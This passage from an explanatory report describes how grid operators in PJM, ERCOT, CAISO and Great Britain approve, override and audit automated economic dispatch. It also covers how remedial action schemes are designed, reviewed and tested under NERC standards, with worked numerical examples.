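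The approval covers the whole set of outputs. Nobody can check the arithmetic for hundreds of generators in two minutes, and PJM does not expect dispatchers to. According to PJM (2019), they generally use their experience to judge whether the outputs make sense. Dispatchers can catch a large error this way, such as a sharp change in a large plant's output for no apparent reason, but they would probably miss a modest error spread over many units.

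When operators approved cases, their choice between solutions was also harder to reconstruct than the solver's choices, which followed from its inputs. In 2019 PJM was running cases every three minutes for target times five minutes apart, so two cases could have the same target time. The operator's choice of which to approve affected both the instructions and the prices. PJM's *Five minute dispatch and pricing* (2019), a stakeholder paper, criticized a lack of transparency and consistency. After an episode of low area control error on 10 July 2018, it asked who approved the cases and by what criteria. PJM moved to the present five-minute cycle on 1 November 2021.

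ERCOT's published rules give the software more authority. *Section 6* (2026), the part of the market rules that covers real-time operation, requires ERCOT to issue base points when each SCED run finishes, about every five minutes. The rule doesn't require anyone to approve the solution before the base points are issued. A control-room procedure could add that step, but under the published rules the software has authority to act unless someone stops it, much like AGC.

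ERCOT checks earlier, at the input stage. Before it activates a contingency limit in SCED, it must verify that the definition of the contingency is accurate and suits the present state of the grid. After the run, the software sends each generator an updated target every four seconds while the unit moves towards its base point. If frequency is off by 0.05 hertz or more and a unit's movement would make it worse, the software follows a written rule that overrides the economic solution and temporarily holds that part of the target constant.

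A dispatch program's authority depends on the role the operator gives it. PJM uses a related program, the intermediate-term SCED, to look further ahead, with its first solution twenty to thirty minutes in the future. Its calculation is much the same, but according to PJM's *IT SCED Overview*, it does not produce the base points sent to generators or the prices that bind them financially. For most plants, it only recommends whether to start.

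### No solution, or a wrong one

A run can fail because the software crashes, data do not arrive or the solver cannot find an answer. When ERCOT's SCED fails to reach a solution, ERCOT must issue a Watch, the most serious of its three warnings ahead of an emergency. The prices from the last successful run stay in force. To set generators' output, ERCOT may relax some transmission limits so that the solver can finish, issue emergency base points (by hand if necessary), or tell generators to keep following their previous instructions. The Watch lasts until SCED can reach a solution without these measures.

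PJM has a similar rule for prices. PJM (2020) proposed using the best available SCED solution when a program or its input data failed. Under either rule, an old solution may not fit new conditions. The mismatch is usually tolerable for a while because demand seldom changes much in five minutes, and AGC can make up the difference as long as it has enough reserve. A sudden plant failure during the same interval would be harder to handle.

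When limits conflict, SCED can still find a solution by breaking a limit and counting a penalty for each megawatt of violation. ERCOT sets this penalty, called the maximum shadow price, for each line limit and for the balance between supply and demand. In the city example, keeping the flow within the limit costs $20 for each megawatt. If the maximum shadow price were only $15, breaking the limit would be cheaper, and SCED would send all 250 megawatts over the lines. Real maximums are much higher, but SCED can still leave a limit unmet, and control-room staff then have to step in.

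SCED can also produce a solution that fits its data but doesn't work on the grid, because the data are inaccurate. Shah gives the example of a solar farm producing 50 megawatts on the receiving side of an overloaded line, where each extra megawatt from the farm would take a megawatt off the line. The farm's owner has left its stated maximum at 100 megawatts, although there isn't enough sun to reach it. SCED instructs the farm to produce 100 megawatts and calculates that the extra 50 will clear the overload. The extra power never appears, so the EMS continues to show the overload and an operator has to call on another plant.

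The solver worked correctly in this case, so checking its answer against its inputs would have found no error. Only a comparison with later measurements could reveal the problem. Shah also notes that PJM assumes a ramp rate of 9,999 megawatts a minute for units that do not submit one, which lets SCED change the dispatch of some wind and solar plants very abruptly from one run to the next.

ERCOT flags data from transmission companies as stale after 20 seconds and restricts how far a single run can move a generator. The base point must be within the unit's ordinary operating range and no further from its measured output than the unit can move in five minutes. This limits the effect of a bad solution before the next run, although repeated errors in the same direction would add up.

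Prices are easier to correct afterwards. If missing, stale or incorrect data led to a significant error, ERCOT must correct the prices, normally before 4 p.m. on the second business day after the day in question. Its board can change them later if ERCOT gives notice within 30 days. These corrections change what market participants owe, but they can't change how the power flowed.

### Why an optimisation could have this authority

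An auditor can check both that a dispatch respects the limits and that no cheaper one does. In the city example, any dispatch that respects N-1 security takes at most 150 megawatts from the distant plant. Each megawatt below that adds $20 an hour, so no permitted dispatch can cost less than $7,000 an hour. Anyone can follow this argument without running or trusting the solver. On a large grid, an auditor can construct the same kind of proof by using the shadow prices to calculate a lower bound on the cost of any permitted dispatch. A permitted dispatch whose cost equals that bound is the cheapest. This works because the usual version of the problem is linear or convex, so it has no false minimum where a solver could get stuck.

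The result is also repeatable, in that any sound solver given the same inputs will find the same minimum cost. The output assigned to each plant can differ if two plants make identical offers, since using either costs the same. To repeat a run, an auditor needs the original inputs, including any changes an operator made by hand, so auditing depends partly on good records.

ERCOT's rules require much of this record-keeping. ERCOT archives the limits that affected each solution and sends monthly summaries to an independent market monitor. If a line's actual or predicted post-contingency flow exceeds its rating for at least 15 consecutive minutes and ERCOT did not activate the limit in SCED, ERCOT must publish an explanation within five days. This requirement is useful because the most consequential mistake may be an omitted constraint, which cannot be detected from the solution even if the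 rest of the problem was solved perfectly.

Agreement on the objective mattered too. Because the objective is simply to minimize cost, a plant owner can dispute how the software applied it, or argue for different rules, without having to guess what it is. When utilities dispatched only their own plants, they had a direct reason to accept the result because they saved on fuel. In a market, a company may lose money when SCED reduces its plant's output, so it has good reason to examine the rules and complain if the software departs from them.

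ERCOT once found such a departure in its own code. Some plants submit a fixed output schedule instead of price offers, so the software constructs substitute offers for them. Under the published rule, the substitute price rises almost to the market's cap one megawatt above the scheduled output. According to the trade outlet Utility Dive, ERCOT's programmers had entered 0.01 megawatts instead of 1, and SCED had used the wrong number for a small group of plants since the market opened on 1 December 2010. Because the rule was public and exact, ERCOT could identify the error and the correct value, but publishing the rule had not prevented the faulty code from being used.

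## When operators override automated dispatch

SCED's instructions usually go out as the solver produced them, but control room operators can change the inputs, replace part of the result or withhold it entirely. Every independent system operator allows this because market models are so complex, according to the *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) from the Department of Market Monitoring at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs the grid in most of the state.

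### Four kinds of override

The two-plant example from the previous section shows what each kind does. The distant plant supplies 150 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour, the most that N-1 security allows, and the local plant supplies 100 megawatts at $40, for a total of $7,000 an hour.

A control-room operator who thinks the load forecast is too low can add to it. If the operator adds 30 megawatts, SCED schedules 130 megawatts from the local plant and the cost rises by $1,200 an hour. The solver treats the addition as real demand, so on a larger grid it may also raise the price or, in a run that looks further ahead, start another plant. If the demand never appears, a later run can reduce the output but can't recover the cost of starting the plant.

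An operator can also lower a line limit, perhaps because a fire is burning nearby or the rating looks too high. If the limit on each line drops from 150 megawatts to 130, the distant plant falls to 130, the local plant rises to 120 and the cost becomes $7,400. This is more precise than raising the forecast, because it shifts generation to the local plant without adding to the total.

The operator can also instruct a plant directly, outside the market, instead of changing an input. Ordering the local plant to produce 120 megawatts gives the same outputs and $7,400 cost as the tighter limit, but the city's price drops from $40 to $20. The local plant's output is now fixed and the lines have room to spare, so the distant plant would supply the city's next megawatt. The local plant needs a side payment of $20 per megawatt-hour, or $2,400 an hour, and the market price no longer reflects the problem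 the operator was trying to solve.

Finally, an operator can block a single instruction or a whole run. CAISO began blocking five-minute runs in 2011 because its staff and market participants were concerned that it was issuing prices and instructions known to be wrong. The software can also block a result automatically, for instance if load appears to halve in one interval. A blocked run affects generators much as a failed run does. PJM's practice of choosing between cases is a milder form of the same power.

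### Load adjustments in California

CAISO solves its real-time market in stages. An hour-ahead run is the last chance to schedule more imports, a 15-minute run follows, and a 5-minute run sets the final dispatch. Since 2017, control-room operators have added large amounts to the load forecast in the first two stages, mainly in the morning and evening, when the demand not met by wind and solar is changing quickly.

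In 2025, operators added an average of about 1,400 megawatts to forecast demand between 6 and 7 p.m. in the 15-minute market, but only 430 in the 5-minute market. They included the extra, almost 1,000 megawatts, in the earlier 15-minute run to have spare capacity that could ramp up if the forecast proved wrong. This also made 15-minute prices higher than 5-minute prices in those hours. CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring called the area an outlier in the western real-time market for both the size and the frequency of its 15-minute adjustments.

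By January 2026 CAISO was describing load adjustment as "a ubiquitous practice" in its *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026), a quarterly presentation to market participants. It had just started a pilot programme to find the root causes of the practice and minimise its use. CAISO presented the pilot's results at the April forum. In January and February 2026 the average hour-ahead adjustment in peak hours was 50 megawatts, down from 1,400 in the same months of 2025, and operators adjusted the load about one per cent of the time.

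Market performance didn't obviously worsen. Scheduled transfers in the 15-minute run matched those in the 5-minute run more closely than before. CAISO also had more generation ready to ramp in most 5-minute intervals than a year earlier, even though the adjustments were meant to provide that capacity. More batteries had been added to the grid in the meantime, so the pilot can't be credited with all of the improvement.

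The pilot ended in early March, and adjustments remained low until July, when they rose again. According to CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance July Report* (2026), hour-ahead additions reached 3,500 megawatts in peak hours, both on the days of the year's highest demand so far and in the last week of the month. Demand across the western grid hit a record on 24 July, while wildfires threatened some transmission corridors and restricted transfers, but CAISO's own peak of 43,625 megawatts was typical for July.

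Day-ahead adjustments, by contrast, became smaller and less frequent. After the day-ahead market closes, CAISO checks that enough plants will be available to meet its load forecast, and it can raise that forecast for safety. It did so in 452 hours in July 2025 and 139 in July 2026. Hildebrandt's memo to CAISO's board, *Department of Market Monitoring report* (2026), puts the average addition at 835 megawatts in July 2025 and 125 in July 2026.

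Between the two summers, on 1 May 2026, CAISO began buying imbalance reserves, which are capacity set aside to cover differences between the day-ahead forecast and real-time conditions. These reserves now provide some of the margin that operators used to add by adjusting the forecast. Payments for them came to about $10.6 million from May to July across the three areas in the market. The reserves probably explain much of the decline in day-ahead adjustments, but not all of it, since adjustments were already minimal between October 2025 and January 2026.

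### Exceptional dispatch and blocked instructions

CAISO calls its out-of-market instructions exceptional dispatches. Energy from these dispatches equalled 0.41 per cent of load in 2025, up from 0.34 per cent in 2024. About 59 per cent of this energy came from plants that operators had ordered to start, or to stay on, at their minimum output. Another 28 per cent came from plants running above their minimum output whose offers were low enough that the market would probably have chosen them anyway. Only the remaining 13 per cent was priced above the market.

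Operators logged fairly routine reasons. They ordered plants to run at minimum output largely to support voltage, which the linear dispatch model leaves out. The main reason for the energy priced above the market was the testing of new plants, which had submitted no offers because they had not yet started commercial operation. Operators also use exceptional dispatch because the software does not include environmental restrictions on certain plants in the Sacramento Delta.

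These overrides added about $8.4 million in costs that market prices did not cover, slightly less than the year before and roughly 0.1 per cent of CAISO's $8.45 billion wholesale bill. The figure excludes any effect on the market price, which the two-plant example suggests could matter more than the side payment.

Operators block whole runs even less often. The monitor's chart shows fewer than 90 blocked five-minute intervals in every quarter from 2023 to 2025, out of roughly 26,000, although the total rose by about a third in 2025. Operators more often block an instruction to a single plant. In 2025, 63 per cent of these blocked instructions were to shut down, so blocking usually kept a plant running that the software would have turned off. Stated causes include faulty measurements and the software's poor representation of pumped storage.

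### Skipped batteries in Great Britain

In Great Britain, the control room makes more of the dispatch decisions. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) uses the Balancing Mechanism, in which power plants and batteries submit prices for raising or lowering their output and the control room accepts the ones it needs. In *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, reports more than 200,000 actions in June 2026, an average of between four and five a minute.

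This workload favours large units. One instruction to a gas plant may deliver as much as separate instructions to several batteries, so a busy operator has a reason to use the gas plant even when the batteries are cheaper. The trade outlet Current± reported that battery developers including Zenobē and Field Energy complained about this in an open letter in 2024. NESO conceded in *Defining, measuring, and addressing skip rates* that smaller units were having difficulty in the balancing market.

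Its main remedy was new software, the Open Balancing Platform, which went live in December 2023 with a bulk dispatch function that lets the control room send many battery instructions at once. NESO's predecessor had to switch bulk dispatch off that month because of technical problems and relaunched it in January 2024. Energy-Storage.news reported in *Great Britain's battery fleet dispatching 47% more energy* that about half of the battery volume was then going through the platform. Dyke says battery dispatch volume has grown by over 1,000 per cent since the platform's launch, though the number of batteries has grown too.

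NESO also extended the maximum length of a battery instruction from 15 minutes to 30, and its plans for 2025 included a dedicated battery dispatch engineer on duty around the clock. A short limit on instructions reduces the risk of calling for energy that a battery no longer holds. GC0166, a later change to the grid's technical rules, addresses this risk more directly by having storage units report how much energy they can deliver or absorb, as NESO's *Skip rates* page explains.

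### What counts as a skip

ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) defines a skip as choosing a more expensive unit for an action that a cheaper one could have delivered. Dyke defines skipping as how often the system "cannot dispatch the cheapest available balancing action" because of other operational factors. The first definition leaves open whether the operator made a mistake, while the second comes close to assuming a good reason for the skip.

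The practical dispute is over which units were really available. Suppose an operator needs 100 megawatts for half an hour. Battery A offers 50 at £80 per megawatt-hour, battery B offers 50 at £90 but has only ten minutes of energy left, and a gas plant offers 100 at £110. The operator uses the gas plant for all 100. The skip rate for this decision is 100 per cent if the calculation counts both batteries as available, because a strict price order would have used only the batteries. It is 50 per cent if the calculation excludes B, because the price order would then have used A and half of the gas plant's offer.

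Companies defined the skip rate in various ways until December 2024, when NESO introduced an official method developed with the consultancy LCP Delta. The method removes ineligible units in stages, and the analytics firm Modo Energy (2025) says the second stage matters most for batteries. A later stage removes units that must run for at least 31 minutes once started. NESO publishes one rate for all balancing actions and another that excludes those taken to manage the network.

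Network limits make skips even harder to count. If the lines out of a windy region are full, a cheap battery inside it can't help customers elsewhere, and discharging it would add to the congestion, so operators are right to skip it. NESO settled on a method for counting skips behind such limits only in March 2026, after consulting the industry.

Skip rates have fallen by the official measure. Dyke reports a fall from 43 per cent in January 2025 to 32 per cent that December. According to ESS News, the average rate for batteries fell from 49 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 38 per cent in the first half of 2026, and the average for pumped storage fell from 59 to 49 per cent. NESO has estimated that skips in energy balancing cost £2.9 million a month, or about £35 million a year.

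Modo Energy's assessment is less favourable, because it found that batteries offered more than twice as much volume in summer 2026 as in the previous summer, but NESO accepted almost exactly the same amount. This doesn't necessarily contradict the official figures. A skip rate counts only offers that were cheap enough to be chosen, while Modo's dispatch rate is the accepted volume divided by all the volume offered. If the additional offers were too expensive, the dispatch rate would halve without any more skips. But battery owners earn money from accepted offers, so a lower skip rate helps them little if NESO isn't accepting more of their volume.

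### Local knowledge or costly habit

Operators may override dispatch because they know something the model does not, as they clearly did in the cases of voltage support, the Sacramento Delta restrictions and faulty measurements. The other interpretation is that overrides are expensive habits that hide faults in the model. If operators add 1,400 megawatts every evening, nobody has to find out why the forecast or the market's reserves are inadequate.

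An operator may discover a real gap in the dispatch model, override the system to work around it, and keep using the override after the gap is gone.

One way to separate them is to suspend the override temporarily and compare the results. CAISO's pilot is the best evidence of this kind, and it suggests that much of the winter adjustment was unnecessary. It does not settle the question for summer, because nobody tested summer days without the additions. Large additions returned in July, when demand was high and there were fires, as one would expect if operators were responding to real risks. A trial on such days would also be more dangerous than one in winter.

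Engineers can also repair the suspected fault and count the overrides again. In November 2025 CAISO changed how its software handled a plant whose stated limits made the problem unsolvable. Previously, the plant was excluded from the market. The new version relaxes the plant's limit just enough to find a solution. CAISO reported fewer market disruptions and fewer of the manual actions that went with them, which had been compensating for a software fault. In Britain, skip rates also fell as NESO improved its software, staffing and data. If most skips had reflected sound judgement about the grid, better tools for sending instructions should have made little difference.

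Replaying a saved run without the override shows what the override cost but not its benefit, which is often a shortage that did not happen, so good overrides are easy to undervalue. Relying on operators' judgment can also cost less than a fixed rule. In 2025 CAISO chose day by day how much forecast error its day-ahead adjustment should cover. It used the most cautious setting, which covers 97.5 per cent of errors, on only 4 per cent of days, and made no adjustment on 52 per cent. The monitor concluded from this record that the new imbalance reserve requirement, which may eventually apply that setting to every hour, could be much too high most of the time.

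### Making overrides answerable

That conclusion was possible only because CAISO had kept records of its adjustments. Its rules also cap a plant's offer price when the operator gives certain reasons for an exceptional dispatch, such as relieving a line where too few sellers compete. The cap limits what a plant owner can gain from knowing that the operator has no alternative.

Blocking leaves a weaker record, and CAISO has proposed to restrict it in one situation. Some slow-starting plants have a gap between two scheduled runs that is barely long enough for them to shut down and restart. If a dispatcher blocks the shutdown even briefly to think it over, the plant has to stay on through the whole gap. Under the proposal, the shutdown would be binding, and a dispatcher who needed the plant would have to override it openly by issuing an exceptional dispatch.

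Day-ahead load adjustments have also become more formal. According to the July forum, CAISO's market manual now lists the conditions for using them, including the load forecast and the amount of reserve the market has bought, though the list still includes "other operational concerns." Federal regulators had earlier approved tariff language describing load adjustment practices CAISO was already using, as RTO Insider noted in *FERC OKs CAISO 'Load Conformance' Practices*.

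Measures of operator overrides can be inaccurate or incomplete. CAISO's monitor found a mistake in its earlier method for counting blocked instructions and warned that previous reports may have overstated the number. In Britain, a skip rate shows that the control room passed over a cheaper unit but does not by itself explain why, so NESO began a root-cause analysis with 38 initial hypotheses. It has also installed a live skip-rate monitor in the control room so that operators can see the pattern as they make decisions.

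The reasons for real-time load adjustments, California's largest override by volume, are still less clear than those for exceptional dispatch. CAISO (2026) was responding in August 2026 to a market participant who had asked what drives the adjustments and how they affect the market.

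## Remedial action schemes

Operators can override dispatch because minutes pass between runs. After some line failures, generators can lose synchronism in less than a second, which is too fast for an operator to respond. A remedial action scheme (RAS) responds instead, often by disconnecting generators or customers that engineers chose beforehand. This allows the same lines to carry more power.

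*Introduction to Remedial Action Schemes (RAS) in the West* (Henneberg, Paull and Nuthalapati, 2017) explains that utilities often install these schemes to meet reliability requirements without building new lines. It lists three problems the schemes address: lines overheating over minutes, voltage collapsing over seconds to minutes, and generators losing synchronism within cycles to seconds.

A remedial action scheme (RAS) deals with threats to the grid other than the faults that ordinary relays clear, as the *Remedial Action Scheme Design Guide* explains. The guide comes from the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), which oversees reliability in the western grid. NERC's definition of a RAS has fourteen exclusions, which keep common protection and control equipment out of the category. Under-frequency load shedding, for instance, is excluded and has its own standard.

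### From arming to action

Suppose several lines carry 1,500 megawatts from a group of hydroelectric plants to a city. If two lines on the same towers fail together, the others can carry only 900 megawatts. Without a RAS, the system operator would have to limit the flow to 900 megawatts at all times and buy the other 600 near the city. If local power costs $20 more per megawatt-hour, as in the earlier two-plant example, the limit adds $12,000 an hour. With a RAS, the lines can carry the full 1,500 megawatts as long as the scheme is ready to trip 600 megawatts of generation the moment both lines fail.

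Making the scheme ready to act is called arming. The amount to arm is the flow minus 900 megawatts, so it is 600 megawatts at a flow of 1,500 and zero at 900 or below. An operator can arm the scheme by hand, or a controller can do it automatically by comparing the measured flow with levels that engineers worked out in advance. Generators come in fixed sizes, so the amount armed can exceed the amount needed. If each unit produces 200 megawatts, a flow of 1,350 requires 450 megawatts, but the operator or controller has to arm three units, or 600 megawatts.

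The scheme may also need to trip more generation than the simple subtraction gives. When the units trip, governors across the network raise output to replace the lost power, including some at plants on the sending side. If these plants supply a tenth of the replacement power, tripping 600 megawatts takes only 540 off the corridor, and the scheme would have to trip about 667 to remove 600.

NERC's *PRC-012-2*, the standard for these schemes, describes several ways to detect that a line has opened. The most common method uses contacts inside the circuit breaker that move when the breaker opens or closes. Another detects current so low that the line must be open somewhere, possibly at the far end. For very fast schemes, engineers may monitor the current in the coil that opens the breaker. That current stops once the breaker has opened, so they usually combine this method with another. Some schemes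 respond to a condition such as an overload, whatever caused it.

The logic then selects an action based on what has happened. In the example, it is little more than "if both lines are open and the scheme is armed, trip the armed units." Engineers once built such logic by wiring a few relays together, and NERC notes that they now use industrial controllers, personal computers and digital relays. In larger schemes, the action depends on the failure and the arming level, but someone has still written down each action in advance.

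The trip command may have to travel a long way, over microwave, optical fibre or the power line itself. According to NERC, noise or the loss of a channel should not cause a false operation, and equipment failures should raise an alarm at the dispatch centre. When the command arrives, breakers at the plants disconnect the armed units, and governors and AGC make up for the lost generation.

### Failing to act and acting falsely

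A RAS can fail to act when it should or act when it should not. Engineers use "dependability" to mean the certainty that it will act when needed, and "security" to mean the certainty that it will not act otherwise. Improving one can easily make the other worse.

Suppose a scheme has several channels, each with its own sensors, logic and communication link. Each channel fails to act in 1 per cent of cases when it should, and acts in 0.1 per cent of cases when it should not. If the channels fail independently, the scheme's overall rates of missed and false action depend on how many channels must agree before it trips anything.

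| Arrangement | Probability of failing to act | Probability of acting falsely |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| One of two | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| Two of two | 0.0199 | 0.000001 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |

If each channel independently has a 0.01 probability of failing to act, a scheme with one-of-two voting has a 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, probability of failing to act, because both channels must fail. But either channel can trip the generators by mistake, so the risk of a false action almost doubles. Two-of-two voting makes false actions less likely but almost doubles the risk of failing to act. With two-of-three voting, the scheme errs only if at least two channels make the same error, so the probability that it fails to act is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. This arrangement reduces both risks compared with a single channel, but it needs a third set of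 equipment.

The best choice depends on how much damage each error would do. In the corridor example, a failure to act could bring down the corridor and perhaps much of the region, while a false action would remove 600 megawatts on an ordinary day, which a large grid should survive. One-of-two voting might be reasonable there, but it would be a poor choice for a scheme that could split the grid in two by mistake.

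Independence between channels matters more than the table shows. If a shared battery failure or software error disabled all three channels once in a thousand occasions, the probability that the two-of-three scheme fails to act would rise from 0.0003 to about 0.0013, and most of that risk would come from the shared cause. Adding a fourth channel with the same battery would barely help. For this reason, NERC advises that redundant schemes draw power from separately protected circuits.

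Engineers can also gain dependability by arming more generation than they need. If three 200-megawatt units would be enough and the scheme arms four, it will still remove 600 megawatts when one breaker sticks. If every breaker opens, however, it will remove 800 megawatts, even when it acts falsely. The grid has to be able to withstand that larger loss.

### Review before service

Most limits on a RAS are applied before it acts. NERC's original review standards left each region to devise its own procedure, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, ruled those standards unenforceable. Henneberg and Erwin describe the replacement, which they helped to draft, in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*. FERC approved PRC-012-2 in September 2017, and it took effect on 1 January 2021. It was still in force in August 2026, when Coyne's *Standards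 Update* (2026) listed no successor among the standards due to take effect. British Columbia's utilities commission (BCUC) adopted the same version in *Order R-6-25* (2025).

Under the standard, the owner of a new scheme must send the reliability coordinator a description of the scheme, the studies behind it and an account of what happens if it goes wrong. The coordinator normally has four months to review these documents, and the scheme can't enter service until the owner has resolved every reliability problem the coordinator finds. NERC chose the coordinator as the reviewer because it has the widest view of the grid and is less likely than other organisations to have a stake in the scheme.

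Before 2021, WECC approved remedial action schemes in the western grid. Its committee of utility engineers now assists the reliability coordinators instead. CAISO runs one of these coordinators, RC West, which has its own checklist and design-review procedure, both listed in CAISO's *Operating Procedures Index List*.

Significant changes to a scheme need the same approval as a new one, but adjusting a setting may not. NERC gives the example of a scheme that must be armed when the flow on two lines exceeds 500 megawatts. Lowering that threshold to 450 megawatts needs no new review if nothing else changes. A new review is needed if the scheme will also monitor for the failure of a third line, or if its logic changes, which would presumably include adding a learned arming rule. Retiring a scheme also requires approval, because the grid may have come to depend on it.

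### Failures the design must allow for

Under most remedial action schemes, the grid must still meet the performance requirements the scheme was installed to satisfy if any one of the scheme's components fails. NERC describes a plant that would become unstable after a nearby short circuit unless a scheme trips one of its generating units. If one failed relay could stop the scheme from acting, the whole plant could lose synchronism, so the design would be unacceptable. The owner could add a second relay, arm extra generation for tripping or provide another automatic action as a backup. A manual backup is acceptable only if operators can complete it within the time the equipment ratings allow.

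The design must also ensure that if one faulty component triggers the scheme falsely, the grid remains stable, failures do not cascade, and flows and voltages stay within their limits. In the corridor example, this means simulating the loss of the armed generators while both lines are in service. If the scheme fails this test, its owner can add a security feature such as two-of-three voting, so that a single fault no longer triggers it.

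Both tests concern one component at a time. They don't cover two simultaneous faults, or a design error that affects every channel.

A scheme is exempt from both tests if the reliability coordinator designates it "limited impact", meaning that neither its failure nor its false action could cause or contribute to a cascade, instability, voltage collapse or similar trouble on the bulk grid. A scheme that sheds a modest amount of load to relieve a single overloaded line might qualify. The drafters reasoned that applying the tests to such schemes would add complexity for little benefit.

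The standard accepted some older regional classifications as a starting point. In the West, these covered schemes whose failure would not violate WECC's performance criteria and would cause the loss of less than 300 megawatts of load and less than 1,000 megawatts of generation. A loss just under those figures would still be serious locally, so "limited" describes the effect on the wider grid rather than on the affected customers.

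### Checks after a scheme enters service

Planning coordinators, the organisations that study the future grid, must re-evaluate every scheme at least once every five years, because the grid changes after a scheme is approved. If a scheme cuts power to part of a city and demand there grows by half, it will disconnect 50% more demand than before. A mistaken activation that was once safe may then cause an overload elsewhere. The evaluation includes checking whether a limited-impact scheme still qualifies as one. The first evaluations of existing schemes were due by 1 January 2026.

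The owner has 120 days to analyse each operation of a scheme and each failure to operate when expected. The analysis must establish whether the right conditions triggered the scheme, whether it responded as designed, whether its action solved the problem, and whether it had any harmful side effects. A scheme can respond as designed and still not solve the problem, for example by tripping too little generation because the grid has changed since the last study. When an owner learns of a deficiency, it has six months to submit a corrective action plan, which it must then carry out.

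Owners must also test how the scheme functions at least every six years, or every twelve for limited-impact schemes. A full test would disconnect generators, so owners may test overlapping segments instead, such as the path from a line sensor to the controller. A correct operation during a real event counts as a test of the segments involved. The six-year interval is a compromise. NERC acknowledges that some regions had been testing every year or two, so an undetected fault could persist for longer under the continental rule. For existing schemes without the limited-impact designation, the first tests are due by 1 January 2027.

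### The California–Oregon scheme

The largest western scheme, WECC-1, protects the California–Oregon Intertie, which is part of the Pacific AC Intertie. Henneberg and colleagues compare the western grid to a doughnut, with lines running in a ring around a nearly empty middle in Nevada and western Utah. California has the largest demand, and much of the generation is in the Pacific Northwest, the Rocky Mountain states and Arizona. A failure of the intertie can overload the weaker lines on the eastern side of the ring.

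WECC-1 can prevent such an overload in several ways. AESO's *Major WECC Remedial Action Schemes (RAS)* (2026), a table that Alberta's system operator publishes but that dates from 2007, lists tripping generators, disconnecting pumps and switching in a braking resistor among them. The resistor briefly turns surplus power into heat, which keeps generators at the sending end from speeding up. In the worst case, WECC-1 can split the western grid in two. It would then disconnect customers in California, which would be short of power, and trip generators around the Northwest, which would have too much.

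The scheme operated on the morning of 14 April 2017. Two of the intertie's 500-kilovolt lines were out of service for planned work when, at 9:34, relays opened a third in northern California. The limit on southward flow fell to 600 megawatts, and the flow on another major path, which carries power west from Arizona, rose to its limit at once. The WECC-1 controller immediately tripped 1,300 megawatts of generation in the Northwest to relieve both paths.

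The controller could disconnect plants including Grand Coulee and John Day on the Columbia River, several of BC Hydro's plants in Canada, and more than a dozen wind farms. No operator in California could have telephoned that many plants in time. The controller had this authority over other companies' equipment because the owners had agreed to the disconnections long before.

### Counts and misoperation rates

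Henneberg and Erwin counted 552 schemes in North America, using WECC's April 2016 database for the West and mostly older figures for other regions. The western grid had 282, just over half. The north-eastern region had 117, and no other region had more than 47. Long distances between power plants and cities, and the resulting stability limits, explain much of the western total.

By September 2017, the West had about 279 schemes. WECC classed 185 as local, 75 as wide-area, and the other 19 as safety nets for more extreme events. Tripping generation was the most common action, used in 134 schemes, and 59 schemes could disconnect customers. The most common trigger was the loss of a line or transformer. These counts are now about ten years old, but they show that most schemes are much smaller than WECC-1.

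Recent performance figures cover protection systems in general, with no separate rate for RAS. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) puts the western misoperation rate for 2024 at 4.55 per cent, the lowest in five years. In the third quarter of 2025, WECC recorded 41 misoperations against 1,208 operations, a rate of 3.4 per cent and the lowest it had seen. However, the number of operations was unusually high, and some earlier quarters had fewer misoperations. WECC reported a rate of 4.3 per cent for the fourth quarter.

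Ordinary relays probably dominate these figures because they operate far more often than RAS do. The rates also combine failures to act with false actions, so they can't replace the 0.01 and 0.001 in the voting example. Henneberg and Erwin explain that if one of two redundant schemes fails but the other works, the standard does not treat it as an incorrect operation, so a record of incorrect operations can miss failures of individual channels.

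Even a separate RAS rate would reveal little about any particular scheme. If a scheme has acted ten times without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 faultless operations, more than most schemes will ever have. The design review and functional tests are therefore more important than the operating record.

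### What operators still control

If a scheme uses manual arming, control-room operators decide whether to arm it. If arming is automatic, they can still take the scheme out of service. NERC's guidance calls for the control room to show at least whether a scheme is in service and whether it is able to operate. A scheme with automatic arming can be in service but unarmed when the flow is low, so operators need to distinguish being in service from being armed.

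Before taking the scheme out of service in the corridor example, the operator would have to reduce the flow from 1,500 megawatts to 900 and find the other 600 elsewhere. Once the scheme is armed and both lines have failed, nobody can intervene. The operator must therefore choose beforehand between a higher flow that relies on the scheme and a lower flow that does not.

Operators also need to know what a scheme would do. The EMS's contingency simulation will be wrong if it leaves out a RAS that would trip 600 megawatts. A team at Peak Reliability, then the reliability coordinator for most of the West, built and maintained models of the schemes for this purpose.

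After a scheme acts, operators restore the grid and help determine whether the action was correct. For major western schemes, an earlier WECC regional standard required operators to look for apparent misoperations within 24 hours and gave protection engineers 20 business days for a fuller analysis. Under a later version, the owner of a scheme that had acted falsely had to remove it within 22 hours if at least two equivalent schemes remained in service. These rules have since been retired in the United States, but they show how quickly a scheme could lose its authority after a mistake.

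### Interaction between schemes

The main objection to RAS is that hundreds of them together make the grid harder to understand, even though each may be sensible on its own. The 279 western schemes form 38,781 possible pairs. Most are too far apart to affect each other, but someone has to determine which pairs can.

Suppose a second scheme protects another corridor that carries power from the same hydroelectric plants. If one storm triggers both schemes, they may together trip more generation than the grid can safely lose. They could also trip too little. If both schemes rely on tripping the same 200-megawatt unit, disconnecting it removes 200 megawatts only once, and one of the corridors may stay overloaded.

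Schemes can also interfere with ordinary protection. NERC gives the example of a scheme that changes short-circuit current by reconfiguring the grid. Relays set for the old configuration may then respond incorrectly. In the Pacific Southwest blackout of September 2011, overloads eventually triggered a separation scheme at the San Onofre nuclear plant (FERC and NERC, 2012).

Engineers reply that they already look for such interactions. The reliability coordinator checks for them before approving a scheme, and the planning coordinator checks again every five years. Each reliability coordinator also keeps a database of the schemes in its area, so a neighbouring company can find out whether a scheme might change the flows on its lines. Without the schemes, utilities would have to build more lines or accept lower flows, and customers would pay for either.

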